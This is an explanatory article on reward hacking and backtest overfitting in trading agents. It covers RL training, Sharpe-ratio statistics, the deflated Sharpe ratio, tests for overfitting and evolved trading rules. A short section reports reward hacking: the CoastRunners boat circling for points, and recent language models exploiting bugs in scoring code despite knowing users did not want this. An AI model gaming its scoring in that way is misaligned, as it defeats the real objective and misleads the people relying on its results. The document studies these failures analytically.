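# Reward hacking in trading agents: learning patterns in past data that fail in live markets

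## How trading agents learn from past prices

A trading agent is a computer program that decides what to buy or sell, when, and how much to hold. Some agents use trial and error to learn a policy, which is a rule that turns market conditions into trades. Others are large language models that take in prices and news and output an order. Before giving either kind money to trade, developers usually test it by running it on past prices and measuring the profit.

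Profit on past data is a stand-in for the designer's true objective, which is profit in future trading, after all costs and at acceptable risk. The score used to train the agent, or to decide which version of it is kept, is the proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective, or harms it. A trading agent can do this by fitting accidents of the historical data, by exploiting errors in a simulated market or, if it is a language model, by recalling later prices from its training data.

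### One training step

Most agents that learn a policy do so through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2019) applies a fairly typical version of this method to 50 futures contracts (standardised agreements to buy or sell a commodity, currency or financial asset at a later date).

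At each step the agent receives a description of the market, called the state. Zhang and colleagues build it from the last 60 observations of several quantities: the closing price, the returns over the past one, two, three and twelve months, and two indicators of trend and momentum that human traders have long used. The agent then picks a position. It can go long (+1), which pays if the price rises, go short (−1), which pays if the price falls, or hold nothing (0). Leaving out one refinement, the reward is

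$$R_t = A_{t-1}\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) \;-\; c\,p_{t-1}\,|A_{t-1} - A_{t-2}|$$

where $p_t$ is the price on day $t$, $A_{t-1}$ is the position chosen the day before, and $c$ is the cost of trading as a fraction of the value traded. Suppose the agent held nothing, goes long on a contract priced at \$1,000, and pays a cost of 0.01%. The next day the price is \$1,004. The reward is \$4.00 minus \$0.10, or \$3.90. Had the agent been short beforehand, the switch would have cost twice as much. (The refinement is that Zhang and colleagues shrink positions when prices have been volatile and enlarge them when prices have been calm.)

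The order of events matters because a program that could use a closing price to trade before that close would profit from information that nobody had at the time, an error called look-ahead bias. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on portfolios designed to be neutral to the general market, includes a minimal trading environment in which an action chosen at one day's close earns the next day's return.

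What remains is the update. The policy is a neural network that gives a probability to each of the three positions. After a run through the data, called an episode, the policy-gradient method nudges the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\; G_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took in state $S_t$, and $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards that followed, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Positions followed by large profits therefore become more likely in similar states. A common variant, which *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) uses, subtracts another network's estimate of the expected reward from $G_t$, so a position becomes more likely only if it earns more than expected.

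This rule reinforces lucky actions as readily as well-judged ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a bad action counts as good as long as the episode's total reward is good, which slows learning. In a card game, luck averages out over many hands because each hand is a new deal. But when an agent trains repeatedly on the same price history, a trade that made money by accident makes money again on every pass, and each update reinforces it further.

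A language-model agent may never go through such an update, but its developer still compares prompts, models or settings by the same score, profit on past data, and keeps the best.

### Backtests and the numbers they produce

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have traded over a past period. In *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe the assumption behind using recorded prices to score trades that nobody made. The state splits into a market part, which evolves regardless of what the agent does, and a private part, such as cash and holdings, which can be updated by accounting. If this split holds, one recorded price path is enough to score any sequence of trades. They consider the assumption reasonable in many applications, including most portfolio management, but much less so in those that centre on large orders.

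In-sample data is what a developer uses to train or choose a strategy. Out-of-sample data is used for neither, and a holdout is out-of-sample data reserved for one final test. Zhang and colleagues retrained their models every five years on all the data available up to that point, then froze them and simulated trading on the following years of historical data, without placing live orders. In these out-of-sample tests, which covered 2011 to 2019, the models were profitable after costs and did better than the classical trend-following rules used for comparison.

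Many projects also use an intermediate set, the validation data. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, describe a competition entry that trades Tesla shares and Bitcoin once a day. They trained on prices up to the end of 2022, tried 180 configurations for each pairing of algorithm and asset, and picked winners by performance between January 2023 and August 2024. The policies never trained on those validation months, but the months still count as in-sample data because they were used to choose the winners. Only the test period, from August 2025 to April 2026, was out-of-sample. How far to trust a winner depends heavily on how many configurations the developer tried, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complain that analysts rarely report that number.

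Raw profit is a poor way to compare strategies, since a risky one can have a good year. The usual correction is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. People normally quote it per year, and convert a daily figure by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252 for US shares. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (Sun, Wang and An, 2021) leaves the risk-free rate out of its definition, and Neagu and colleagues set it to zero. Both choices inflate the ratio when interest rates are high.

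Beta measures an agent's exposure to general market moves, and alpha is the return that those moves do not explain. For example, an agent might average 14% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, while a risk-free deposit pays 4%. Its excess return is ten points, and its Sharpe ratio is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If its beta is 1.5, it tends to gain or lose 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. If the market averaged 10%, six points above the deposit, market exposure accounts for 1.5 × 6 = 9 points of the agent's excess return, and its alpha is the remaining point. An investor could have earned the other nine points by borrowing money and buying an index fund.

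Authors use "alpha" loosely. Neagu and colleagues train their agent on what they call an alpha reward, the agent's return minus the return from simply holding the asset. This in effect assumes a beta of one. An agent that held cash through a crash would score well on this measure while earning nothing.

### Reward hacking, and a boat

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to play it. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit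 other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

An agent can hack its reward without intending to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) says that earlier, simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviours more or less by accident, and training then reinforced them. By contrast, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that recent language models exploited bugs in scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. A reinforcement learning trader that sees only prices is much more like those simple algorithms. Reward hacking also has a formal definition, and it is debatable whether an agent that has merely fitted noise meets it.

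Trading papers sometimes acknowledge that an agent's training reward can differ from its trading performance. *Quantum Reinforcement Learning Trading Agent for Sector Rotation* (2025) describes an agent for the Taiwanese stock market that receives a reward of 1.0 whenever the industry sector it picks is among the next period's top ten. The paper calls this a proxy reward and warns that a policy may score highly on it in training but do badly in realistic backtests. This can happen because a sector can finish in the top ten of a falling market and still lose money.

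### One recorded past and an unknown future

An agent rewarded directly for profit can still learn patterns that fail in live markets. Even if the reward accounts for all trading costs, it is calculated on one recorded price history, while the designer wants future profit. The policy that scores highest on that history buys before every rise and sells before every fall, and a sufficiently flexible network can partly do this by recognising particular days.

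Neagu and colleagues started each training episode on a random day so that the agent could not memorise a fixed sequence. But six of the agent's 15 inputs encode the day of the week, the day of the month and the month, which together nearly identify a date. For example, Monday 16 March occurred only twice in the Tesla training years, in 2015 and 2020. It is unknown whether any agent used these inputs to recognise dates, because the researchers left testing the agents with groups of inputs removed to future work.

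The gap between training and test was large in any case. One of the four algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, gained 114,462% on Tesla in training and 2.54% in the test. These totals are not directly comparable, because the training period has 2,835 trading days and the test 256, and Tesla itself rose 7,634% over the training years. PPO's gain works out to about 0.25% a day in training, against 0.15% for holding the shares, and about 0.01% a day in the test, against 0.06%. The agent therefore went from well ahead of the shares to behind them, even though the test was easier in one respect, because it had no trading costs. Two of the other three algorithms beat Tesla shares in the test, gaining more than 50%. The test used later historical data, and 256 days is a short trial.

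A trading agent that does well on past prices can fail in live markets for four reasons: a short record contains chance patterns, the data or simulator has errors, the simulation omits trading costs and market impact, and markets change.

Chance regularities come from having too little data. Bai and colleagues list small samples and low signal-to-noise ratios among the main obstacles to advanced models in finance. Twelve years of daily prices for a share provide only about 3,000 observations. In a hypothetical five-year record, a share happens to rise on seven of the eight Fridays that fall on the 13th, and the agent learns to buy the evening before. A regularity that arose by chance in a finite sample is called a noise pattern. Overfitting means fitting such patterns, so that performance falls on new data.

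Errors in the data or the simulator produce artefacts, regularities that exist only because of how someone collected the data or simulated the trades. For instance, if a database records a 6 p.m. company announcement as having come out that morning, the agent can buy on the news at noon. Such timing errors are easy to make. Neagu and colleagues move Tesla articles published after 16:00 UTC to the next trading day and describe that hour as the US market close, which is four or five hours later. Their error is harmless because it only delays the news, but an error of the same size in the other direction would have let the agent trade on news before it was published.

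Simulations that leave out trading costs and market impact, the price change that an agent's own orders cause, make trades look more profitable than they could have been. For example, a simulated agent might buy half a day's normal volume of a small company's shares at the last quoted price, when an order that size would have driven the price up several per cent. Bai and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed either assumed zero slippage (the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets) or did not discuss it. Some newer environments are stricter. The one in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) charges for impact and caps each trade at a fraction of daily volume. Without such charges, an agent's profit may come from a real price pattern that is too small to cover the costs of trading on it,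 which makes the profit an artefact of the simulation.

An agent can also fail because the market changes. A faded pattern is a regularity that was real in the training period but later weakened or vanished. For example, an agent might learn to buy the day before a large fund makes its regular month-end purchase, and the fund might then change its schedule. A change in the market's overall direction can do similar damage even if no specific pattern fades. In the Neagu study, Bitcoin rose 289% in the validation period and fell 34% in the test period. The agent with the best validation Sharpe ratio, 2.11, had a ratio of −0.55 in the test. The authors suspect that selecting agents by their performance in a rising market favoured policies that had learned to stay long.

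Noise patterns, artefacts and faded patterns can all produce large profits in a backtest and none afterwards, so a failed test on later data does not show which of them is the cause. Artefacts are the easiest to identify, because the profit disappears when the error is corrected and the original period is rerun. Noise patterns and faded patterns both remain profitable in that rerun, so separating them takes other evidence, such as whether the pattern also held in similar markets that the agent never saw. The difference matters because someone who traded a faded pattern in time would have made money, while a noise pattern would have made money only by luck.

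## Profits found in random prices

When a strategy makes money on historical prices and then stops working, it is hard to prove that the original pattern was noise, because nobody knows the process that generated the prices. With computer-generated prices, a researcher can create a series in which no trading rule has a positive expected profit, then search it for rules that would have made money. Any pattern the search finds must be noise.

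In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) tested a trading strategy on a random walk of 800 days. Each day's price was the previous day's price plus a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. The strategy traded once a month and had four settings: the day to enter the market, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to exit early (a stop-loss), and whether to go long or short. They tried every combination on the first 400 days and kept the one with the highest Sharpe ratio, 1.62. On the next 400 days, that combination had a Sharpe ratio of −1.02.

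No configuration could have had a positive expected profit. The strategy sets its position before the computer draws the next price change, and that change averages zero, so the expected gain on any day is zero whether the strategy is long, short or out of the market. A stop-loss changes when the strategy exits but not its expected profit. When Sun and Lyuu ran the winning configuration on 2,000 new random walks, its Sharpe ratios averaged close to zero, and 1.62 was an outlier among them.

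The search succeeded because it had few trades to fit. One trade a month over 400 days is about thirteen trades, if months have 31 days as in the paper's illustration. With so few, some combination of entry day and holding period is likely to catch most of the rises by chance.

The Sharpe ratio of −1.02 was also due to chance. A Sharpe ratio measured over 400 days has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so a strategy whose true ratio is zero could easily score −1.02. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar demonstration, which produced a ratio of 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 out-of-sample.

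Conventional statistics can make the best of many rules look reliable even when prices are random. In their 2014 paper, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 monthly rules on about four years of random daily prices. The best rule bought on the eleventh business day of the month and held for four days, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the other rules tried gave a less than 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. Someone who traded the rule and lost money might wrongly conclude that it had captured a real effect, which disappeared once other traders exploited it.

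The expected profit of such a rule can also be below zero. Trading costs turn a zero expected profit into a loss. Bailey and colleagues add that if a strategy's accumulated profit tends to drift back towards a long-run level, the configurations that did best in the first half of the data tend to do worst in the second. They showed this in simulations where half of any deviation from that level disappeared after about 138 observations. They conclude that a good backtest is a sign of future losses when nobody has controlled for overfitting. The random walk cannot support so strong a conclusion, because its past changes do not affect its future ones. The conclusion depends on how often the profits of real strategies revert in this way.

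### The expected best score

A Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years is an estimate. If the true ratio is zero and returns are independent and normally distributed, the estimate is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{y}$. For five years that is about 0.45, so a single worthless strategy has only about a 1.3% chance of scoring above 1. With $N$ independent worthless strategies, the expected score of the best one is approximately

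$$E[\text{best of } N] \approx \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{y}}, \qquad m_N = q_1 + \gamma\,(q_2 - q_1)$$

Here $q_1 = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $q_2 = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/(eN))$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\gamma$, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. On average, one of the $N$ strategies exceeds $q_1$, and the best one is usually a little above it. For large $N$, the maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean lies a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from $q_1$ to $q_2$.

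For 45 tries, the two quantiles are 2.010 and 2.401, so $m_N$ is 2.010 + 0.577 × 0.391 ≈ 2.24. Dividing by √5 ≈ 2.24 gives an expected best of 1.0. For 1,000 tries, the quantiles are 3.090 and 3.376, so $m_N$ is about 3.26 and the expected best is 1.46.

Solving the formula for $y$ gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best of $N$ worthless strategies down to a chosen Sharpe ratio $S^*$, a developer needs about

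$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{m_N}{S^*}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{(S^*)^2}$$

years of data.

| Independent tries | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Years needed to keep the expected best at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The expected best score rises slowly with the number of versions tried, but it is much easier to test more versions than to get more years of data. A strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and Bailey and colleagues calculate that the best of 128 worthless versions would score above 2.6 on one year of data. They describe the minimum backtest length as necessary, but say a backtest that meets it can still be overfit.

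The formula assumes independent tries, but related trading rules overlap. A rule that buys on day 11 and holds for four days makes nearly the same trades as one that holds for five. For 8,800 independent tries over four years, the expected best would be about 1.9. The search described above reached 1.27, about what 100 independent tries would produce. A single run is only a rough guide, but it suggests how far the number of rules tried can overstate the number of independent tries.

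The same arithmetic applies to Neagu and colleagues' Bitcoin agent, which had a Sharpe ratio of 2.11 in validation. They tried 180 configurations, and the best of 180 independent, worthless strategies would be expected to score about 2.1 over the twenty months of validation. The agent's score was therefore weak evidence of skill. This doesn't prove that the agent was merely lucky, because the configurations were related and Bitcoin's rise in those months would have lifted any agent that was mostly long.

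Comparing the scores of neighbouring configurations can sometimes show that a profit is probably due to chance. Sun and Lyuu tested a rule that buys when a short-term average price rises above a longer-term one, using every pair of averaging periods up to 28 days. On a random walk, the Sharpe ratio varied erratically from one pair to the next, and the best pair's score came from only four trades. On a second artificial series, in which prices fluctuated around a fixed level and some versions of the rule were profitable, the scores varied smoothly and the pairs close to the best one also scored well.

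### What training adds

In these experiments the candidate strategies existed before the search began, and the search only chose among them. Training also changes the candidates. The reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on historical data can be split into two parts:

$$\hat{R}(\pi) = V(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

$V(\pi)$ is the policy's true value, the average reward it would earn over all the price histories that the market could have produced. $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the error that comes from using only the history that the market did produce. Rerunning a policy on the same prices does not change its error.

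Averaging over $K$ episodes would divide the error's standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$ if every episode were independent, like a new deal in a card game. The randomness from the agent's choice of positions, which it samples from the policy's probabilities, does average out this way. The price error $\varepsilon$ does not, because every episode draws on the same recorded prices. More passes therefore give the agent a more precise estimate of $V + \varepsilon$, and only more history would give it a better estimate of $V$. Neagu and colleagues started each episode on a random day, which changes the order in which the agent sees the recorded price moves but adds no new ones.

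Each update adjusts the policy's parameters to increase $V + \varepsilon$. On a random walk without trading costs, $V$ is zero for every policy, so all the improvement comes from $\varepsilon$. On real prices, an update can increase both terms, and the training score doesn't show how much each contributed.

A flexible network can find much larger profits in random prices than a search over four settings can. Suppose it could recognise every day of a random walk, which has no pattern to learn, and take the right side of each price move. If the daily moves have a standard deviation of 1, its average daily gain would be about 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.60. Its annualised Sharpe ratio would be (0.80 / 0.60) × √252, or about 21.

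Bailey and colleagues demonstrated a milder version in their 2016 paper. One of their programs builds a forecasting equation from sums, powers and lags of past returns, changing it step by step to raise the Sharpe ratio. On random returns, it tended to reach higher in-sample Sharpe ratios than the search over monthly rules. They attribute this to the flexibility of such equations.

Sun and Lyuu propose to address the fixed error by scoring strategies on many artificial price histories generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates price paths while another learns to tell them from the training paths. They tested the method in simulated markets, where the true price process was known. They classified a configuration as effective if its Sharpe ratio was positive on more than 75% of paths, and compared the classifications based on GAN paths with those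 based on the true process. The two agreed for 73% to 100% of configurations, depending on the market and the strategy. In a market with an upward trend, however, the method rejected 22 of the 28 buy-and-hold configurations that were effective under the true process.

A bigger obstacle to using the method on real prices is the lack of data. Sun and Lyuu trained each GAN in these tests on 10,000 paths from the true process, but a real market supplies only one. They point out that splitting ten years of a share's prices into months yields only 120 samples. A GAN trained on so few may memorise them, and a strategy tested on its output would then again be scored on chance patterns in the original prices.

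### How much of a winning score to believe

If some strategies really are profitable, the best score among many reflects both skill and luck. How much of each depends on how widely true Sharpe ratios vary. Suppose they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a developer measures them over five years. The variance of the true ratios is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance of the measurement error is 1/5 = 0.20. The expected true ratio of a strategy that scored 1.5 is then

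$$\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.20}\times 1.5 \approx 0.47$$

Less than a third of the measured score is expected to persist. The best of about 200 such strategies would score 1.5 on average, so this is an ordinary result for a modest search.

The expected true ratio is sensitive to the assumed spread, which nobody observes directly. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is only 0.07. With the original standard deviation of 0.3, twenty years of data would raise the expected ratio to 0.96.

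This calculation suits strategies specified before anyone looked at the data, but not a policy that training has fitted closely to the data. The same rule would shrink the memorising network's ratio of 21 to 6.5, which is more than twenty standard deviations from the assumed average of true ratios and is not a believable forecast for any strategy.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a test that accounts for the number of tries and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) sets out the formulas and applies the test to trading strategies found by language models.

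The first step is to collect the Sharpe ratios of all $N$ tries, calculated per day and not annualised, and to measure their standard deviation, $\sigma_S$. The second is to compute the score that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

$$S_0 = \sigma_S\, m_N$$

The multiplier $m_N$ is the same as before, and the observed spread of the tries takes the place of the theoretical one. The last step compares the winner's daily Sharpe ratio, $\hat{S}$, with this threshold:

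$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat{S}-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-a_3\hat{S}+\frac{a_4-1}{4}\hat{S}^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of daily returns. The skewness $a_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $a_4$ measures how often extreme returns occur. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a common minimum is 0.95.

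A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years (1,260 trading days) and normally distributed returns has a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.999 if it was the only strategy tried, because the threshold is then zero. If it was the best of 45 tries whose annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.45, the threshold rises to an annual ratio of 1.0 and the deflated ratio falls to 0.87. If it was the best of 1,000 tries with the same standard deviation, the deflated ratio is 0.54. Non-normal returns matter less here. A skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10 lower the deflated ratio for 45 tries from 0.87 to 0.84.

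The deflated ratio of 0.87 comes from comparing the winner with a hypothetical strategy whose true ratio equals the threshold, then allowing for the full measurement error of a single strategy. It is not the chance that the strategy is any good, and the remaining 13% is not the chance that luck alone produced the score. Under the same assumptions, the best of 45 worthless strategies would have only about a 1.8% chance of scoring 1.5 or more, so the deflated ratio is the stricter test. *Backtesting*, an article on multiple testing in finance, uses a more direct method. It converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio, the estimate divided by its standard error, and generally requires a higher t-ratio when there have been more tests. The strategy in the example has a t-ratio of 1.5 × √5, or about 3.4, which would pass at the 5% level for 45 independent tries but not for 1,000.

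For the deflated ratio to be reliable, the developer has to count every try, including abandoned ones, and the count should reflect how many of them were independent. If the developer records dozens of near-copies of one strategy, their scores will be similar, so the spread $\sigma_S$ will be small and the threshold will be too low. The formula also assumes that returns on different days are independent.

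### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another way to test a selection procedure is to repeat it on different parts of the data and see whether the winners keep winning. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define that probability as the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample score ranks below the median of all the candidates out-of-sample. They estimate it as follows:

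1. Put the daily profits and losses of all $N$ candidates in a table, with one column per candidate and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, typically 16, keeping the days within each block in order.
3. Choose eight blocks as the in-sample half and use the other eight as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the candidate with the best in-sample Sharpe ratio and record its rank in the other half.
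5. Calculate the share of splits in which the winner's out-of-sample rank was at or below the median.

If all the candidates are equally worthless and their returns are independent, the winner's rank in the other half is random, and the estimate should average around 50%. An estimate near zero means that the winner in one half also tends to rank well in the other. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies with an estimate above 5%. Their examples include a backtest with an estimate of 74% and a real investment strategy with one of about 4%.

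The method uses every block for both selection and testing, which is an advantage over a single holdout when data is scarce. Bailey and colleagues also object that a holdout test does not account for how many strategies the developer tried. The objection is strongest when the developer has used the holdout before or already knows how the market behaved in those years. If neither applies, a single test of the winning strategy is fair however many were tried, but it is weak, because on a random walk about half of the selected strategies will make money in the holdout period by chance. In their 2014 paper, Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who avoided the problem of prior knowledge by announcing a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of data. Six months is still very short, since an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from that much data has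 a standard error of about 1.4.

The overfitting test ranks candidates against each other, so it can give a low estimate of overfitting even when every candidate loses money. Strong dependence between one day's returns and the next can distort its comparison of blocks. The test also cannot detect bad data. Gencay planted a strategy with access to future prices, and the strategy passed both this test and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

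The test can also miss overfitting that happens during training. Bailey and colleagues state that their definition covers the selection of a strategy, not the fitting of the model behind it. Suppose a developer trains 50 networks on all five years of data and fills the table with their profits from the same data. Both halves of every split are then training data, so a network that has memorised the whole period will rank first in both, and the estimated probability of overfitting will be close to zero. The test is informative only if the table contains returns from days on which the agents did not train. It can then help to screen reinforcement learning agents, including ones that trade cryptocurrencies.

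### Counting the tries of a neural network

Both tests need a record of what the developer tried, and for a neural network it isn't obvious what counts as a try. At a minimum, each combination of settings counts, and so does each random seed (the number that sets a network's starting parameters and random choices) if the developer keeps the best result. Comparing saved versions to decide when to stop training adds more tries. So does changing the inputs or the reward after a disappointing backtest, and few people record those changes. Other people may also have done some of the search, as when a developer copies a network design that became popular because it did well on the same years of share prices.

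Training a single agent also involves many tries. A network that is updated 100,000 times has been 100,000 slightly different policies, each adjusted in response to its score on the same data. The training run should count as many more than one try, but fewer than 100,000, because consecutive policies make almost identical trades. For a finite list of strategies, Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent tries with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of return series. This works for 180 finished agents but less well for a training run, because the formula for the expected best assumes that the tries were drawn without regard to the errors in the data, and the direction of each update depends on those errors.

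Language-model agents that write strategies are easier to monitor in one respect, because software can log each proposal separately. Gencay notes that such an agent can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any result. His system records every distinct strategy it evaluates and uses that record to set the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio.

Instead of counting the strategies tried, a developer can run the whole procedure, including training, tuning and selection, on many sets of random prices. The best score from each run shows how well the procedure does when there is no pattern to find. The score on the real history has to beat nearly all of these to count as evidence of a real pattern. For large networks, this takes a lot of computation. The random prices should share features of the real ones that affect the search, such as the tendency of volatile days to cluster. Each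 run also has to include every choice the developer made by looking at results.

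## Trading rules evolved by genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm evolves trading rules from random formulas. It scores each formula by the profit it would have made on past prices, then combines pieces of the high scorers into new formulas. Unlike a search over a fixed list, it can produce rules that nobody had thought of. Economists have evolved rules on real prices and tested them on decades of later data. Some of the patterns in these prices may be genuine.

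### How the algorithm breeds a rule

Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, applied the method to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each of their rules is a formula that turns past prices into a daily buy or sell signal. The building blocks are moving averages, highs and lows over a number of days, arithmetic, comparisons, and logical terms such as "and" and "not". A buy signal means holding the index the next day, and a sell signal means earning the risk-free interest rate. One trial runs as follows:

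1. The program creates 500 random rules and scores each on five years of daily prices. The score, called fitness, is the rule's return after trading costs minus the return from holding the index throughout.
2. It picks two parent rules at random, favouring high scorers, and replaces a piece of the first with a piece of the second. This is recombination. Occasionally it inserts a random piece instead, which is a mutation.
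3. The new rule takes the place of an old one, usually a low scorer. Five hundred replacements make a generation.
4. After each generation, the program runs the best rule on the next two years, the validation period, and saves it if it beats the best rule saved so far.
5. The trial ends after 50 generations, or after 25 without an improvement in validation.

Suppose one parent rule buys when today's price is above its 50-day average, and the other buys when the price is above its highest level of the past 30 days. Recombination can produce a rule that buys only when both conditions hold.

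The returns on days when the rule holds the index cancel out of the fitness score, which leaves

$$\text{fitness} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{out}} (f_t - r_t) \;-\; (n-1)\,k$$

Here $r_t$ is the index's logarithmic return on day $t$, $f_t$ is the risk-free return, $n$ is the number of round trips (a purchase and a later sale), and $k$ is the cost of one round trip. A rule can therefore gain only by being out of the index on days when it returns less than the risk-free rate. At Allen and Karjalainen's main cost of 0.25% per purchase or sale, $k$ is about 0.5%.

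The validation period removes some rules that fit only the training years, but the survivor can still owe its place to luck.

### Shares and currencies

Allen and Karjalainen repeated the procedure on ten training periods, the first starting in 1929 and the last in 1974, and tested each set of rules on all the following years to 1995. Their 100 trials produced 89 rules. After costs, the rules trailed the index in nine of the ten test periods, by an average of about two percentage points a year. Only 17 of the 89 beat the index.

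The rules had some ability to forecast. In seven of the ten test periods, the index's average daily return was higher than usual when the rules held it and lower than usual when they did not. Allen and Karjalainen attribute most of this to the well-known correlation between one day's index return and those of the days just before. But the rules made 3.8 trades a year on average, and if each was a round trip, trading costs took about 1.9 percentage points a year, nearly the whole shortfall. Rules evolved with costs of only 0.1% traded 18 times a year and still trailed the index in six of the ten periods.

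Other researchers also found forecasting ability without profit. Pereira (1999) reported this result for Australian shares in *Forecasting Ability But No Profitability*. In *Intraday Technical Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market*, Neely and Weller (1999) evolved rules for intraday currency trading and found stable patterns but no excess returns after realistic costs. Such patterns are real and persistent, but too weak to cover the cost of trading on them.

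The S&P 500 rules were out of the market on 43% of days, so they carried less risk than the index. Their annual returns had a standard deviation of 10.0%, against 14.7% for the index. *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets* (Neely, 1999) found that adjusting for risk improved the rules' relative performance, but not enough to show that they beat the index.

Some results are more favourable, but they depend on details of the test. In an earlier draft, *Using Genetic Algorithms to Find Technical Trading Rules* (written in 1995 and posted in 1998), Allen and Karjalainen trained only on 1963–69 and reported positive excess returns after costs over 1970–89. The published article uses ten training periods to guard against a lucky choice of dates. *GP-evolved Technical Trading Rules Can Outperform Buy and Hold* describes rules for monthly prices that beat the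 index, at least when dividends are left out. Leaving them out favours the rules, because someone who held the shares throughout would have collected every dividend.

Results differed for currencies. Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1996), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, used nearly the same procedure on six exchange rates, with 1975–77 for training, 1978–80 for validation and 1981–95 for the test. Their rules were always either long or short, and they measured returns in excess of interest. They kept 100 rules for each exchange rate and reported the average, so the result does not depend on choosing the best rule afterwards. The average excess return was positive for every exchange rate. Across all six it was 2.87% a year after costs, against 0.6% for holding the foreign currency. The rules for the dollar against the German mark did best, at 6.05%.

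Some individual rules were still overfitted. The dollar–mark rule with the highest validation score lost 2.7% a year in the test, one of only four rules out of 100 that lost money. It made 456 trades in fifteen years, compared with an average of 107. When Neely and colleagues evolved new rules with the simulated trading cost doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, 99 of the 100 were profitable. Setting the cost higher in training than in reality penalizes frequent trading, which is one way a rule can fit noise.

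Complicated rules were not necessarily overfitted. One of the best dollar–mark rules had 71 components, but nearly all were redundant. It amounted to holding marks if the exchange rate had been above its 250-day average on each of the previous two days, and it earned 7.8% a year.

### Telling noise from fading

A trading rule fitted to noise should stop being profitable as soon as the training and validation data end, while a rule based on a real pattern that later faded should stay profitable for a while. The currency rules were profitable over fifteen years of data not used to evolve them, which is hard to explain if they had only fitted noise in the 1970s data.

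Neely and colleagues also applied the dollar–mark rules, unchanged, to the other five exchange rates. The rules returned an average of 3.76% a year, compared with 2.23% for the rules evolved for those markets. Three of the five rates also involve the dollar, so the five results are not independent of one another. The researchers then ran all 100 dollar–mark rules on random walks made by shuffling the actual daily changes. Only about 1% of these random series gave as high a return as the real one.

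*The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Neely, Weller and Ulrich, 2006; final version published 2009) tested rules from five earlier studies, including the genetic-algorithm rules, on the years after each study's data ended. All five sets did worse. The original profits might have been a product of searching the data and of journals' preference for surprising results, in which case returns should drop suddenly at the end of the original sample. Or the profits might have been real until other traders learned to compete for them, in which case returns could decline at almost any time and speed.

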